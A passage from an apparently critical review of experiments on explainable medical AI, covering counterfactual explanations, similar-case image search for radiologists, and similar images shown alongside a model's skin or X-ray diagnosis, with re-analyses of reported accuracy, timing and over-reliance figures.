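|---|---|---|
| Vasopressor | 22 of 30 acceptable | 7 of 30 acceptable |
| Ventilator | 18 of 30 acceptable | 12 of 30 acceptable |

DiCE, an older method, did badly partly because its values weren't limited to what is physically possible. In one example, it lowered a patient's blood oxygen saturation from 98% to −98%. Lee and Chew also used DiCE, but they restricted which measurements it could change and by how much.

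Even with the better method, the physicians rejected 20 of the 60 counterfactuals overall. A clinician who regularly sees implausible counterfactuals may stop reading any of them. But a counterfactual that accurately showed a model's reliance on something irrelevant would also fail both the physicians' test and the ophthalmologists' grading of retinal images. Nagesh and colleagues did not ask the physicians to make decisions about patients. They raise the concern that their explanations give physicians still more graphs to read.

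### Laypeople who predicted a classifier's answers

In the largest of these experiments, Mertes and colleagues tested GANterfactual, their GAN method for explaining a classifier that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. They recruited 118 people through an online work platform, and only eight reported any experience in health care. The researchers randomly assigned each person to see counterfactuals or a heat map from either LIME, which highlights whole patches of an image, or LRP, which marks individual pixels.

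Each participant saw 12 chest X-rays, six of which the classifier had misclassified. A slider faded the original X-ray into the counterfactual or the heat map. Participants first said whether they thought the patient had pneumonia, then predicted the classifier's output, and finally saw it.

The counterfactual group predicted the classifier's answers about 1.5 standard deviations better than either heat-map group. If the scores were normally distributed, the average person in the counterfactual group did better than roughly 93% of each heat-map group. The counterfactual group was also more satisfied with the explanations, by 0.70 standard deviations compared with the LRP group and 0.64 compared with the LIME group. It trusted the system more than the LRP group did, but not significantly more than the LIME group. The LIME group understood the system less, and Mertes and colleagues suggest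 that its trust may not have been justified.

Part of the counterfactuals' advantage in prediction may come from the task. A counterfactual is always meant to show the opposite class, so if the lungs became clearer as the participant moved the slider, the classifier had probably labelled the original as pneumonia. Anyone who noticed this could infer the classifier's answer from the direction of the change. The heat maps gave no such clue, because they marked only the regions that supported the classifier's answer, whichever it was.

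The participants' written descriptions of how the classifier worked are better evidence of understanding. The counterfactual group more often mentioned the cloudiness of the lungs, which was the key feature. People who saw heat maps tended to name places, such as the abdomen or the spine. The difference was 0.85 standard deviations compared with LRP heat maps and 0.66 compared with LIME heat maps.

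The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* rates this experiment as the most methodologically rigorous study it covers. But the experiment provides very little evidence about clinicians, because its participants were laypeople who learned that cloudy lungs suggest pneumonia, which every radiologist already knows. Mertes and colleagues also warn that experts might find the strong changes in their counterfactuals exaggerated.

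The main task also did not measure diagnosis. Participants had to predict the classifier's answers, which were wrong for six of the 12 patients. The researchers asked for participants' own diagnoses mainly to stop them confusing these with the classifier's, and did not report whether the explanations made the diagnoses more accurate. The counterfactual group felt more confident that they could detect pneumonia in future, but the study did not measure how well they could do so, so it is unclear whether that confidence was justified.

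### Trust in a simulated adviser

Few experiments include both counterfactuals and similar cases. *User Trust Towards an AI-Assisted Healthcare Decision Support System* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared them with a probability and a plain-language explanation. Twenty university students played the part of people with a chronic disease and decided whether to accept a simulated system's advice on a drug dose. A medical expert sometimes supported the advice and sometimes opposed it, and sometimes there was no expert opinion. Each student made three decisions in each of the 12 combinations of display and expert opinion.

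| Explanation | Trust (out of 7) | Advice followed | Time per decision | Skin conductance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain language | 5.03 | 73% | 6.8 s | 4.4 |
| Counterfactual | 5.60 | 84% | 9.5 s | 4.4 |
| Similar case | 5.52 | 79% | 7.6 s | 4.5 |
| Probability | 5.20 | 78% | 7.1 s | 5.3 |

Counterfactuals produced significantly more trust than plain language, but similar cases produced nearly as much. Overall differences between formats in how often students followed the advice fell just short of significance (p = 0.060), although the format mattered when there was no expert opinion. Expert opinion had a much larger effect. Students followed 96% of the advice an expert supported and 64% of the advice an expert opposed.

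Tao and colleagues also recorded heart rate and skin conductance, which rises with sweating. Skin conductance was lower with counterfactuals than with probabilities. They interpret this as a sign that the students were more relaxed because they trusted the system more. That may be right, but skin conductance also changes with effort and excitement. The format affected heart-rate variability too, but comparisons between individual formats showed no clear difference.

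The study did not measure whether the students' decisions were correct, so following more of the advice cannot count as an improvement. The counterfactuals described an unwelcome outcome, such as needing more medication after failing to follow self-care instructions. The researchers suggest that this explains the extra trust, because it alerted the students and made them more likely to agree. That is a little worrying, since such a warning could be just as persuasive when the recommended dose is wrong.

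Research outside medicine has had similarly mixed results. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), people relied on an AI system more when they saw counterfactuals that gave a range of values than when they saw no explanation, but counterfactuals that gave single values had no significant effect. The increase disappeared when the researchers hid key features from the participants. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) describes an earlier study in which neither counterfactuals nor examples made people's own predictions more accurate, and people followed an app's advice even when it was wrong.

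### How a counterfactual can expose an error or support it

Whether a counterfactual helps a clinician notice a wrong answer probably depends on why the model was wrong. The shrinking port was an easy case because the classifier had reacted to an object that a radiologist could recognise and dismiss. A heat map over the port might have given the same warning, but it would have been more likely than the video to draw attention to a nearby shadow.

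Suppose instead that a patient's heart is of normal size but looks larger because the X-ray beam passed through her from front to back. A classifier reports an enlarged heart. In the counterfactual image, the heart shrinks and everything else stays the same. The radiologist sees that the classifier responded to heart size, which is the correct feature, and may trust the wrong answer more. The counterfactual accurately shows which feature the classifier used, but not that the classifier misjudged it.

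The comparison may add to the problem by making the patient's own X-ray look more abnormal beside an artificially small heart or unusually clear lungs than it would alone. None of these experiments tested for this effect, but it seems most likely with methods that exaggerate the change. A counterfactual that stops as soon as the AI's answer changes would at least show how close the decision was, and a barely visible difference would give the clinician a reason to doubt the answer. A well-calibrated confidence score could give her much the same warning more quickly.

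Counterfactuals can also make a right answer look wrong. One of Cohen and colleagues' radiologists believed that the classifier sometimes reported a pneumothorax, air trapped around the lung, because it had detected a chest tube. Doctors insert these tubes to drain the air, so some patients with a tube still have a pneumothorax. If the counterfactual removed the tube, a radiologist who correctly saw that the classifier had relied on poor evidence would still be wrong to conclude that the patient's lung was normal. To avoid this mistake, she has to reassess the X-ray herself.

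Lee and Chew hoped that counterfactuals would prompt this kind of independent review. Their participants took extra time, which is consistent with that but could just reflect reading. The effect may also wear off. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested counter-explanations, a related aid that gives users reasons to doubt an AI system's answer. Showing counter-explanations when users' trust was high reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23%. Showing them all the time helped less, and in one setting high-trust users did worse than with no counter-explanations. The researchers suggest that people examine such explanations less closely when they always appear. A hospital system that attached a counterfactual to every result might have the same problem.

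### The missing experiment with clinicians

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have measured clinicians' diagnostic accuracy with counterfactuals in an adequate sample. *Features of Explainability* (2022) reported that many user studies of counterfactuals had too few participants or test items, and that some had no control group. This is still broadly true of studies with clinicians.

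Researchers have run larger experiments on other kinds of explanation. Chanda and colleagues' eye-tracking study included 76 dermatologists. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, researchers randomly assigned 101 physicians to work alone or with one of three formats of advice from a language model. Researchers could therefore recruit enough clinicians for larger experiments on counterfactuals, although counterfactual images take more preparation than text.

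If clinicians accept 60% of a model's wrong answers without counterfactuals and 50% with them, such an experiment would need roughly 390 independent decisions about wrong answers in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Lee and Chew's therapists made 35. If each clinician judged ten wrong answers, each condition would need about 39 clinicians, and probably more, because decisions by the same person tend to be alike. The experiment would need at least as many right answers, to check that the clinicians had not simply become more suspicious of every answer. It should also include both mistakes like the port and mistakes like the heart that only looked enlarged, since an average over the two kinds could hide a benefit for one and harm for the other.

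## Reader studies of similar-case search as a reference tool

Several reader studies have tested similar-case search as a reference tool, which radiologists consult much as they would a textbook or Google. The software in these studies gives no diagnosis, so the similar cases do not explain a model's answer. The results therefore can't show whether similar cases would help a clinician judge such an answer, although writers on explainable AI often cite them as if they could. The two uses are easy to confuse because the technology is the same. Spada and colleagues list both diagnostic support and the explanation of AI predictions among the applications of image retrieval.

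### Orbital MRI

Rumberger and colleagues tested their search tool for MRI scans of the eye and its socket with 36 radiologists at the Charité hospital in Berlin, 28 of whom had little or no experience with such scans. Each radiologist diagnosed eight cases, four with the tool and four without it. They could use Radiopaedia, Google and their other usual references throughout. Half the radiologists had the tool for the first four cases and half for the last four, so practice and fatigue should have affected both conditions about equally. A specialist marked the answers without knowing whether the tool had been available, and counted a diagnosis as correct if it would have led to the right treatment.

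The radiologists made the correct diagnosis in 91 of 144 readings (63.19%) without the tool and 106 of 144 (73.61%) with it (p = 0.049). If the readings were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the gain would be roughly 0 to 21 percentage points. One fewer correct diagnosis with the tool would probably have raised the p-value above 0.05. A study would need about 310 readings in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of this size.

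The paper's abstract reports larger gains. Accuracy was 55.88% when radiologists used only their usual references, 70.59% when they used only the search tool and 83.33% when they used both. These figures group the readings by which references the radiologists chose to use, not by which were available to them.

They also leave out every reading in which the radiologist used no reference. Rumberger and colleagues excluded these because radiologists skipped the references only when they recognised the disease immediately, which creates a "strong selection effect". But the exclusion creates another selection effect, because it removes 43 readings from the condition without the tool and only 11 from the condition with it. The radiologists were right in about 80% of these 54 readings. Because the tool was one click away, they apparently opened it even for cases they would otherwise have diagnosed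 immediately, and those easy cases then counted in the tool's favour.

Suppose the tool had been useless, so that the radiologists got 91 of 144 readings right in both conditions. If 43 readings that were 80% correct were removed from the condition without the tool, accuracy there would be about 56%. Removing 11 such readings from the condition with the tool would leave about 62%. A useless tool would appear to raise accuracy by six points. Actual accuracy across all readings with the tool was 73%, so selection could account for perhaps a third of the apparent gain.

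The 83.33% figure needs even more caution. It comes from 30 readings, 21 of them by residents, and the radiologists chose whether to use both kinds of reference. A radiologist who keeps looking after a search may be unusually careful, or may want to confirm a promising diagnosis. The analysis adjusted for differences between radiologists and between cases, but it could not adjust for why someone opened a second reference.

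Reading times have the same problem. Readings took almost the same time on average with the tool available (257 seconds) as without it (260 seconds). The abstract instead reports that radiologists were 29% faster when they used only the search tool (236 seconds, compared with 334 for the usual references) and 19% slower when they used both (396 seconds). The 334-second average excludes readings in which radiologists looked nothing up, which took about 80 seconds on average. Radiologists looked something up in 92% of readings with the tool and 70% without it, which roughly cancelled out the time saved by shorter searches.

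Average accuracy rose for 21 of the 48 cases, stayed the same for 18 and fell for nine. For three cases it fell from 66.66% to 0%. Only three radiologists read each case in each condition, so this was a fall from two correct diagnoses to none. If radiologists get a case right half the time with or without the tool, this would happen by chance in about one in 21 such cases, so a few such falls among 48 cases are not surprising. They might still reflect real harm, because Rumberger and colleagues did not evaluate whether confusing or irrelevant search results misled the radiologists.

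The test cases favoured the tool because the archive contained examples of every disease in the test. In a hospital, some patients will have a disease that the archive lacks, and the tool will still return a page of the most similar cases of other diseases.

### Lung CT

Röhrich and colleagues tested their lung CT tool on 108 scans, 100 of them from patients with widespread disease of the lung tissue. Four residents and four attending (fully qualified) radiologists each read 27 scans without the tool and later 27 different scans with it. They could use books and the internet in both phases. The paper reports that with the tool, reading time fell by 31.3% and "overall diagnostic accuracy" rose from 34.7% to 42.2% (p = 0.083).

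Those accuracy figures are not overall figures. They cover only the readings in which a radiologist looked something up, as the paper's own table shows:

| Readings | Correct without the tool | Correct with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing looked up | 52.9% of 121 | 58.3% of 60 |
| Something looked up | 34.7% of 95 | 42.2% of 154 |
| All readings | 44.9% of 216 | 46.7% of 214 |

Over all readings, accuracy rose by 1.8 points, from 97 correct diagnoses to 100. Other publications have repeated the misreading. Health Imaging's *Content-based AI system decreases read times by 31% while increasing accuracy* gives 34.7% and 42.2% as the overall result. *Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists in high-resolution CT* (Böttcher, van Assen and colleagues, 2025) cites the same two figures as evidence that search tools help experienced radiologists.

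Accuracy rose more within each group (5.4 points in the first and 7.5 in the second) than overall (1.8 points) because cases moved between the groups. Radiologists tend to look things up when a case is hard. With the tool, they also looked up cases of medium difficulty. This left only the easiest cases in the first group and added relatively easy ones to the second, so both averages could rise without anyone diagnosing better.

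The same movement affects the time saving. Average reading time fell from 279 to 222 seconds, or by 20%. The 31.3% comes from a statistical model that adjusts for whether the radiologist looked something up. But the tool made radiologists look things up more often, which takes time. The adjustment leaves out that added time, so the 20% is closer to the saving a radiology department would notice.

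Even the 20% may not be due to the tool, because every radiologist used it in the second phase, 9 to 15 months after the first. By then the residents had written a median of 739 chest CT reports, up from 528. All eight radiologists also knew the procedure and may have wanted to finish. Röhrich and colleagues point out that the attending radiologists sped up too, although their experience had grown proportionally less. This suggests that experience isn't the whole explanation, but it doesn't rule out familiarity with the study. Giving half of the radiologists the tool first, as in the orbital study, would have controlled for both.

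The change in accuracy may have been small partly because the tool's archive labels patterns rather than diseases. Of the 108 scans, 47 showed non-specific interstitial pneumonia or definite, probable or indeterminate usual interstitial pneumonia, which are forms of lung inflammation or scarring that can share the same patterns. Röhrich and colleagues recommend adding confirmed diagnoses to the archive. They also designed the study to detect a gain of 12 points, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

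The company that makes the tool, contextflow, was heavily involved in the research. According to the conflict-of-interest statement in the company's copy of *BigMedilytics Clinical Study* (2022), five of the authors held posts there, including its chief scientist and chief medical officer. The lead author was a consultant to the company. These ties don't make the measurements wrong, but an independent repetition with a balanced order would be more useful than another analysis of the same data.

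### Three studies of one product

Three teams tested versions of the same product and obtained very different gains, so differences between search tools cannot fully explain why results vary. The product, Siemens Healthineers' Similar Patient Search, also searches lung CT scans using a region that the radiologist draws, but it lists diseases instead of patterns. For each disease, it shows example images and an entry from a reference work by the medical publisher Thieme.

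Pogarell, Bayerl and colleagues (2021) reported the largest gains in *Evaluation of a Novel Content-Based Image Retrieval System*. Three final-year medical students and three radiology residents read 50 scans without help, then read them again with the software within two months. The students' accuracy rose from 18%, 28% and 44% to 84%, 82% and 90%. The residents' accuracy rose from 56%, 56% and 70% to 94%, 90% and 96%. Each student was more accurate with the software than any resident was without it.

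In *AI co-pilot*, Haubold, Zeng and colleagues (2023) used a similar design with five residents and 50 scans of mostly rare diseases. Residents could list up to three possible diagnoses for each scan. On average, they included the correct one for 9.2 scans (18.4%) without the software and 16.8 (33.6%) with it. The 81.8% improvement given in the abstract is the relative increase in a score that also deducts points for wrong alternatives. That score rose from 17.6 to 32.0 out of a possible 150. The gain varied widely between residents. One went from six correct diagnoses to 19, and another from 10 to 11.

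Böttcher and colleagues studied only two residents and divided 28 scans into two sets of 14. The residents read the first set without the software in session A, then reread it six weeks later in session C, when they had to use the software. They read the second set in sessions B and D, when the software was optional.

| Session | Scans | Software | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Set 1 | Not allowed | 10 of 28 (35.7%) |
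| B | Set 2 | Optional | 15 of 28 (53.6%) |
| C | Set 1 | Required | 13 of 28 (46.4%) |
| D | Set 2 | Optional | 15 of 28 (53.6%) |

The abstract reports a rise in accuracy from 35.7% to 53.6%, which the paper tests by comparing session A with session D (p = 0.302). The two sessions used different patients, so the second set may have been easier. On the same scans, accuracy rose from 35.7% to 46.4%. That is three more correct diagnoses, all by one resident, while the other got five of 14 right both times. The rise in confidence reported in the abstract also comes from comparing different patients. On the first set of scans, the residents reported high confidence in nine of 28 readings with or without the software, although their low ratings fell from 13 to eight. The paper concludes that the software improves accuracy and confidence, but 28 readings per session are far too few to support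 that conclusion.

### Why the gains differ

Two other studies tested retrieval with larger groups of readers. In *Content-based Image Retrieval by Using Deep Learning for Interstitial Lung Disease Diagnosis*, Choe, Hwang and colleagues (2022) asked eight readers to diagnose 80 patients, each with one of four lung diseases. Two weeks later, the readers diagnosed the same patients again after being shown the three most similar scans and their diagnoses. Accuracy rose from 46.1% to 60.9% (p < 0.001). Spada and colleagues summarise a 2025 study by Park and colleagues in which nine readers classified 100 scans by their pattern of usual interstitial pneumonia. When the readers saw the three most similar scans, they were more accurate, whatever their experience, and agreed with one another more often.

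The table uses results for all readings and, for Böttcher and colleagues, results for the same scans.

| Study | Readers | Other references allowed without the tool? | Accuracy without the tool | Accuracy with the tool | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Röhrich and colleagues | 4 residents, 4 attending radiologists | Yes | 44.9% | 46.7% | 1.8 |
| Rumberger and colleagues | 36 radiologists | Yes | 63.2% | 73.6% | 10.4 |
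| Böttcher and colleagues | 2 residents | Yes | 35.7% | 46.4% | 10.7 |
| Choe and colleagues (2022) | 8 readers of varying experience | Yes, according to Rumberger and colleagues | 46.1% | 60.9% | 14.8 |
| Haubold and colleagues | 5 residents | No | 18.4% | 33.6% | 15.2 |
| Pogarell and colleagues | 3 residents | No | 60.7% | 93.3% | 32.7 |
| Pogarell and colleagues | 3 students | No | 30.0% | 85.3% | 55.3 |

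**Other references.** The gains were larger when readers without the tool had nothing to consult. This is to be expected, because those studies compare the tool with no help at all, whereas a radiologist would normally look up a puzzling scan. Haubold and colleagues acknowledge that their residents would probably have done better with the usual sources, and that their study cannot show whether the software is more useful than a good book. But access to references doesn't fully explain the size of the gains, since Choe and colleagues found nearly the same gain as Haubold and colleagues.

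Similar Patient Search displays textbook entries as well as images. In the study by Pogarell and colleagues, readers could also filter the results by clinical features, such as whether a disease is chronic, infectious or linked to smoking. A student might have found the right answer by reading about each disease on the list and hardly looking at the similar scans. To isolate the effect of the image search, a study would need a comparison group with the textbook and filters but no image search, and none of the three studies of this product had one.

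How readers gave their answers may also matter. Pogarell and colleagues' readers typed in their diagnoses, so a student who had never heard of Swyer-James syndrome, a rare condition in which one lung looks abnormally dark, could not name it without help. The software displayed such names, which made the task less like recall and more like multiple choice. Haubold and colleagues' residents chose from a list of 85 diseases in both rounds, so they already had the names, which may be one reason their gain was smaller.

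Both teams counted an answer as correct if any of up to three diagnoses was right, and a list of diseases makes it easy to fill in all three. This does not seem to have inflated Haubold and colleagues' result, because the average number of wrong diagnoses per resident was almost the same in both rounds (84.0 and 83.6). Pogarell and colleagues' students still scored 81.3% with points deducted for wrong alternatives.

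**Experience.** Inexperienced readers have more to gain, and Pogarell and colleagues' students gained more than the residents. However, the residents, who reached 93.3% with the software, could not have matched the students' 55-point gain. Haubold and colleagues' residents, who had 6 to 26 months of CT experience, gained much less than Pogarell's students. In the lung study by Röhrich and colleagues, overall accuracy rose by half a point for residents and about three points for attending radiologists, differences that could easily be due to chance.

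The orbital study breaks down its results by experience only for the tools that radiologists chose to use. Senior radiologists were right in 11 of 27 readings with their usual references and 24 of 31 with the search tool alone. Board-certified radiologists below that rank were slightly less accurate with the search tool. There is no obvious reason why the tool would help residents and senior radiologists but not those in between, and the groups were small, so chance is a likely explanation.

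**Case mix.** Pogarell and colleagues chose patients whose diseases were in the software's archive, selected representative scans by hand, and gave readers a short history with the main symptoms. Haubold and colleagues gave readers only the patient's age and sex, which probably made their cases harder with or without the software. Böttcher and colleagues used four common patterns, so their residents had less need to be reminded of rare diseases.

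Similar scans may help less when a radiologist already has the right two diseases in mind, because the search can return examples of both. But in Choe and colleagues' study, readers improved on two diseases that radiologists often confuse, from 52.4% to 72.8% on usual interstitial pneumonia and from 42.9% to 61.6% on non-specific interstitial pneumonia. The test patients came from the same collection as the archive, which contained only four diseases. A search among dozens of diseases in patients from another hospital would be harder.

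All the teams in the table except Rumberger and colleagues tested their tool in the second round, and in every study except the one by Röhrich and colleagues, the readers had already seen the same scans. Pogarell and colleagues argue that they prevented learning by giving no feedback and changing the order of the scans. But a student who could not identify a disease might still have read about it before the second round. This seems unlikely to explain the whole 55-point gain in accuracy, but it could explain some of it.

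Haubold and colleagues investigated the problem more thoroughly. Their residents agreed not to discuss the cases or take courses on the subject between rounds. A year after the round with the software, three of them read the scans again without it, and their scores did not rise significantly, which suggests that repeated exposure to the scans did not help much. When they read the scans again with the software later that day, their scores rose significantly. This is decent evidence that the software helped, though a second look on the same day may have helped too. The evidence would be stronger if the scores had clearly fallen when the software was taken away, but the article reports only that they did not rise significantly.

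The orbital study is the best guide to what a hospital might gain. It had the most readers, balanced the order of the two conditions, allowed ordinary references in both, and tested a tool built around confirmed cases instead of textbook entries. A gain of about ten points would matter to patients, but the results are also consistent with almost no gain.

### Time saved or added

The effect on reading time depends largely on what the search replaces. In Haubold and colleagues' study, residents averaged 205 seconds per scan with nothing to consult and 251 seconds with the software, an increase of about 22%. The difference shrank to 13 seconds, or 7%, in the second half of the cases as they got used to the software. In a hospital, looking up a disease in a book would also take time, so the software would probably add less time there than it did in the study.

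Böttcher and colleagues timed the examination of the scan separately from the search for information. On the first set of scans, the median time for examining the images fell from 104 to 54 seconds when the residents had to use the software, while the median time for searching rose from 31 to 81 seconds. Total time fell from 166 to 145 seconds, which could easily be chance (p = 0.356). The residents may have examined the images faster because they had seen them before, or because they relied on the search to find out what to look for. The second possibility would be a concern if they overlooked abnormalities outside the region they had drawn as a result.

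On the second set, with the software optional, total time fell from 159 to 102.5 seconds (p = 0.006). The residents used the software in 15 readings, down from 18, so the software alone is unlikely to explain the drop in time.

### Do trainees learn from it?

Residents might also learn from a search tool. One who sees confirmed examples of a rare disease beside her patient's scan may recognise it next time without help. In the study by Böttcher and colleagues, residents got 15 of 28 diagnoses right in both sessions on the second set of scans, though they became faster. Spada and colleagues describe this study as showing a learning effect, especially for residents, but the gain in speed is evidence that the residents learned to use the software or remembered the scans, not that they became better at diagnosis.

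The residents in Haubold and colleagues' study also sped up. Their time per case fell by 33.8% between the first and second halves of the round with the software, compared with 17.0% in the round without it. The researchers suggest that the residents were learning the software, the diseases or both. In the later round without the software, the residents were reading the same 50 scans for a third time, so it is hard to tell from that round whether any knowledge of the diseases lasted.

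A better test would give one group of trainees the search tool for several months and another group a textbook, then ask both to diagnose new patients without help. None of these studies did this. Pogarell and colleagues conclude that the software reduces the experience needed for an accurate diagnosis, but their results support this only for diagnoses made while using the software.

### When the search results act as advice

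Most of these tools put one disease at the top of a list, and a tired radiologist could treat it as the answer even though the tool does not give a diagnosis. Böttcher and colleagues report that the scans retrieved in the study by Choe and colleagues matched the patient's disease 80% of the time. A reader who copied the diagnosis of a retrieved scan would probably have done better than the study's readers, who achieved 60.9%. Because the archive contained only four diseases, the search was similar to a classifier.

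Copying could also make readers agree more without making them more accurate. Agreement among Choe and colleagues' readers, measured on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.32 to 0.47. Some of this increase must come from the additional correct diagnoses. But all the readers saw results from the same program, so wrong results could have led them all to the same mistake.

The results of Similar Patient Search also depend on where the radiologist draws the region. In Böttcher and colleagues' study, one resident drew an average of 2.26 regions per patient and the other drew 1.06. The first disease retrieved shared at least one imaging pattern with the marked region in 78% of the first resident's searches and 70% of the second's. A trainee who does not notice the important abnormality will search for something else, and the software will return plausible matches for that. It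 will also return diseases for a healthy lung, because its archive contains no normal scans. The residents correctly identified all the normal scans in the study, but there were only four.

Haubold and colleagues argue that misleading results had no major effect because none of their five residents did worse overall with the software. But readers can do better overall and still be harmed by the software on individual cases, as the averages in the orbital study show. To measure over-reliance on a search, researchers would have to record which disease appeared first and compare readers' diagnoses of the same scans with and without the tool, separately for searches that put the right disease first and those that did not.

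## Experiments in which similar cases accompany a model's diagnosis

The radiologists who tested similar-case search were not shown a model's diagnosis. When similar cases appear beside a diagnosis, they may help a clinician check it, but they may also make a wrong diagnosis more convincing. In the largest experiment on this combination, Xu and colleagues tested 623 laypeople, 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, according to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. The preprint and its supplement give detailed results for each type of display.

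### Laypeople followed the model more, right or wrong

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four displays. The simplest showed only the model's diagnosis and its confidence. Each of the others added either a heat map, three similar images from label-restricted retrieval, or a short written justification of the diagnosis by GPT-4V, an older model that handles images and text. Half of the participants diagnosed each photograph before seeing the model's answer and could then change their diagnosis, while the other half saw the model's answer from the start.

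The laypeople had to decide whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a naevus. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after people who had already made their own decision saw the model's answer. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Display | All 12 images | Model right (10 images) | Model wrong (2 images) | Model accuracy needed to break even |
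|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 | 63% |
| With heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 | 62% |
| With similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 | 61% |
| With written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 | 61% |

The overall gain with similar images is a weighted average: (10 × 10.9 − 2 × 17.0) / 12 = 6.3 points. If *g* is the gain when the model is right, *l* the loss when it is wrong and *p* the share of cases it gets right, the overall change is *pg* − (1 − *p*)*l*. This is zero when

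*p* = *l* / (*g* + *l*)

For similar images, that is 17.0 / 27.9, or 61%. If the model had been right on only half of the images and people had responded to it the same way, the display would have lowered their accuracy by about three points. People might follow a model less once they noticed it was often wrong, but they would need to learn the true diagnoses to notice, and someone checking a mole at home usually doesn't learn them.

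Compared with the diagnosis alone, similar images added 2.3 points when the model was right and subtracted another 2.4 when it was wrong. At those rates, adding the images helps overall if the model is right more than about 51% of the time. However, the images may have made no difference, since their advantage across all 12 photographs was 1.5 points, with a 95% interval from −1.9 to +5.0.

Accuracy fell more when the model was wrong than it rose when the model was right, partly because people had more right answers to give up. Suppose that laypeople working alone were right about 70% of the time, whether or not the model was. They would then have disagreed at first with 30% of the model's right answers and 70% of its wrong ones. After seeing the similar images, they would have switched to the model's answer in about 36% of the disagreements where it was right and 24% of those where it was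 wrong. With the diagnosis alone, the figures would have been 28% and 21%. On this assumption, people switched somewhat more readily when the model was right, but the images made them switch more often whether it was right or wrong.

Nearly all of the improvement across the four displays was on naevi (harmless moles), where accuracy rose by 11.1 points. On melanomas it rose by 0.5 points, which could easily be chance. The model therefore mostly corrected false alarms and did little to help people recognise cancers.

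### Clinicians gained mainly from the diagnosis itself

In three experiments, clinicians improved substantially when they saw a model's answer, but adding similar cases made no significant further difference.

The physicians in the study by Xu and colleagues had a much harder task than the laypeople. For each photograph, they typed as many as three possible diagnoses. Most photographs showed one of four diseases: atopic dermatitis (a form of eczema), pityriasis rosea (a rash that clears up by itself), Lyme disease or cutaneous T-cell lymphoma (a cancer that appears in the skin). Without the model, the physicians' first diagnosis was right for only 11.5% of photographs, and at least one of their diagnoses was right for 16.1%. The table shows how many percentage points each display added.

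| Display | First diagnosis right | Any of three diagnoses right |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +25.8 | +45.0 |
| With heat map | +21.6 | +48.8 |
| With similar images | +21.0 | +43.8 |
| With written explanation | +17.7 | +36.9 |

MIT's report that clinicians performed best with only the model's prediction holds for their first diagnoses, but they did best with the heat map when any of their three diagnoses could count. The differences between displays are too uncertain to support a ranking. For first diagnoses, clinicians did about five points worse with similar images than with the prediction alone, with a 95% interval from 18 points worse to 8 points better.

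All these gains would probably be smaller if physicians used the model on ordinary patients, because the researchers chose the photographs so that the model would be right about 79% of the time. In tests of the model itself, its balanced accuracy on the four main diseases was 47.8%.

Solomon and colleagues tested 25 radiologists and 44 other physicians on chest X-rays. Each physician read 12 X-rays and chose from 14 possible findings. Three X-rays came with no AI, three with the model's diagnosis, three with the diagnosis and a heat map, and three with the diagnosis and four confirmed examples of that diagnosis. The researchers call this last display two-factor retrieval, in which the program has to retrieve suitable examples and the physician has to see that they match the patient's X-ray.

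The paper says that physicians using two-factor retrieval had the highest "overall accuracy (70%)". Its own table shows that this figure covers only the X-rays on which the model was right. The model was right on two-thirds of them, which gives these overall figures:

| Display | Model right | Model wrong | All X-rays (weighted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% | 38% |
| Diagnosis only | 64% | 27% | 52% |
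| Diagnosis and heat map | 65% | 25% | 52% |
| Diagnosis and confirmed examples | 69% | 27% | 55% |

The model's diagnosis raised accuracy by about 14 points, and the examples added about three more. With 207 readings for each display, the 95% interval for those three points would run from roughly −6 to +13, even if all the readings were independent. Detecting such a small gain reliably would take more than 4,000 readings for each display.

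According to the paper's abstract, two-factor retrieval particularly helped radiologists who had low confidence in their decision. But the 25 radiologists made only 75 readings with the examples, and only some of those were low-confidence, so the claim is better treated as a hypothesis to test than as a finding.

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues tested a model that estimates the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image of its head. The model is a version of ProtoPNet, so the display could show the prototypes (patches of training images) that had contributed to the estimate. The researchers removed weak connections from the network so that four prototypes would account for an average of 80% of its reasoning, up from 42%.

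Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar estimated the age in 65 images by eye. They repeated the task at least a day later with the model's estimate, and at least a day after that with both the estimate and the prototypes. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the estimate, and then to 14.3 with the prototypes added. Only the first improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.008, compared with p = 0.6 for the second).

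The second p-value comes from a test that assumes different people took part in each round, although the same people took part in both. The paper also lists each person's change, which allows a more sensitive comparison. Average error fell by 1.4 days when the prototypes were added, with a 95% interval from a fall of 4.5 days to a rise of 1.7 days. The prototypes may have helped a little, but practice may also have helped, because everyone saw the prototypes in the last round.

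Clinicians in all three experiments would have done better by copying the model. The primary care physicians' first diagnosis was right for about a third of photographs after they had seen the output of a model that was right for 79%. The physicians in Solomon and colleagues' experiment were right 55% of the time with the examples, while the model was right 67% of the time. The ultrasound model was off by 9.4 days on average, about five days less than the clinicians who used it with prototypes.

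Much of what clinicians lost therefore came from rejecting right answers or relying on them too little. Similar cases could help if they persuaded clinicians to accept those answers. The rise from 64% to 69% on X-rays that Solomon and colleagues' model got right may reflect such an effect, but it could easily be due to chance. The result for primary care physicians was in the opposite direction. In a hospital, nobody knows in advance which of the model's answers are right, so an aid that only made clinicians agree more would also lead them to accept more of the wrong ones.

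### Does comparing cases expose the model's mistakes?

Supporters of similar-case displays expect that comparing cases will keep people from agreeing blindly with the model. Xu and colleagues suggest that designers of tools for the public might prefer similar images to written explanations because the images "encourage active comparison rather than passive acceptance". If comparison has this effect, people should lose less accuracy on the model's wrong answers when they see similar images than when they see only the diagnosis.

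The laypeople lost more, 17.0 points compared with 14.6. With the written explanation they lost 21.1 points, but the difference between the two displays could easily be chance (p = 0.389). Even a real difference would show only that three pictures mislead people less than persuasive prose does, and a designer could reduce the harm further by showing neither.

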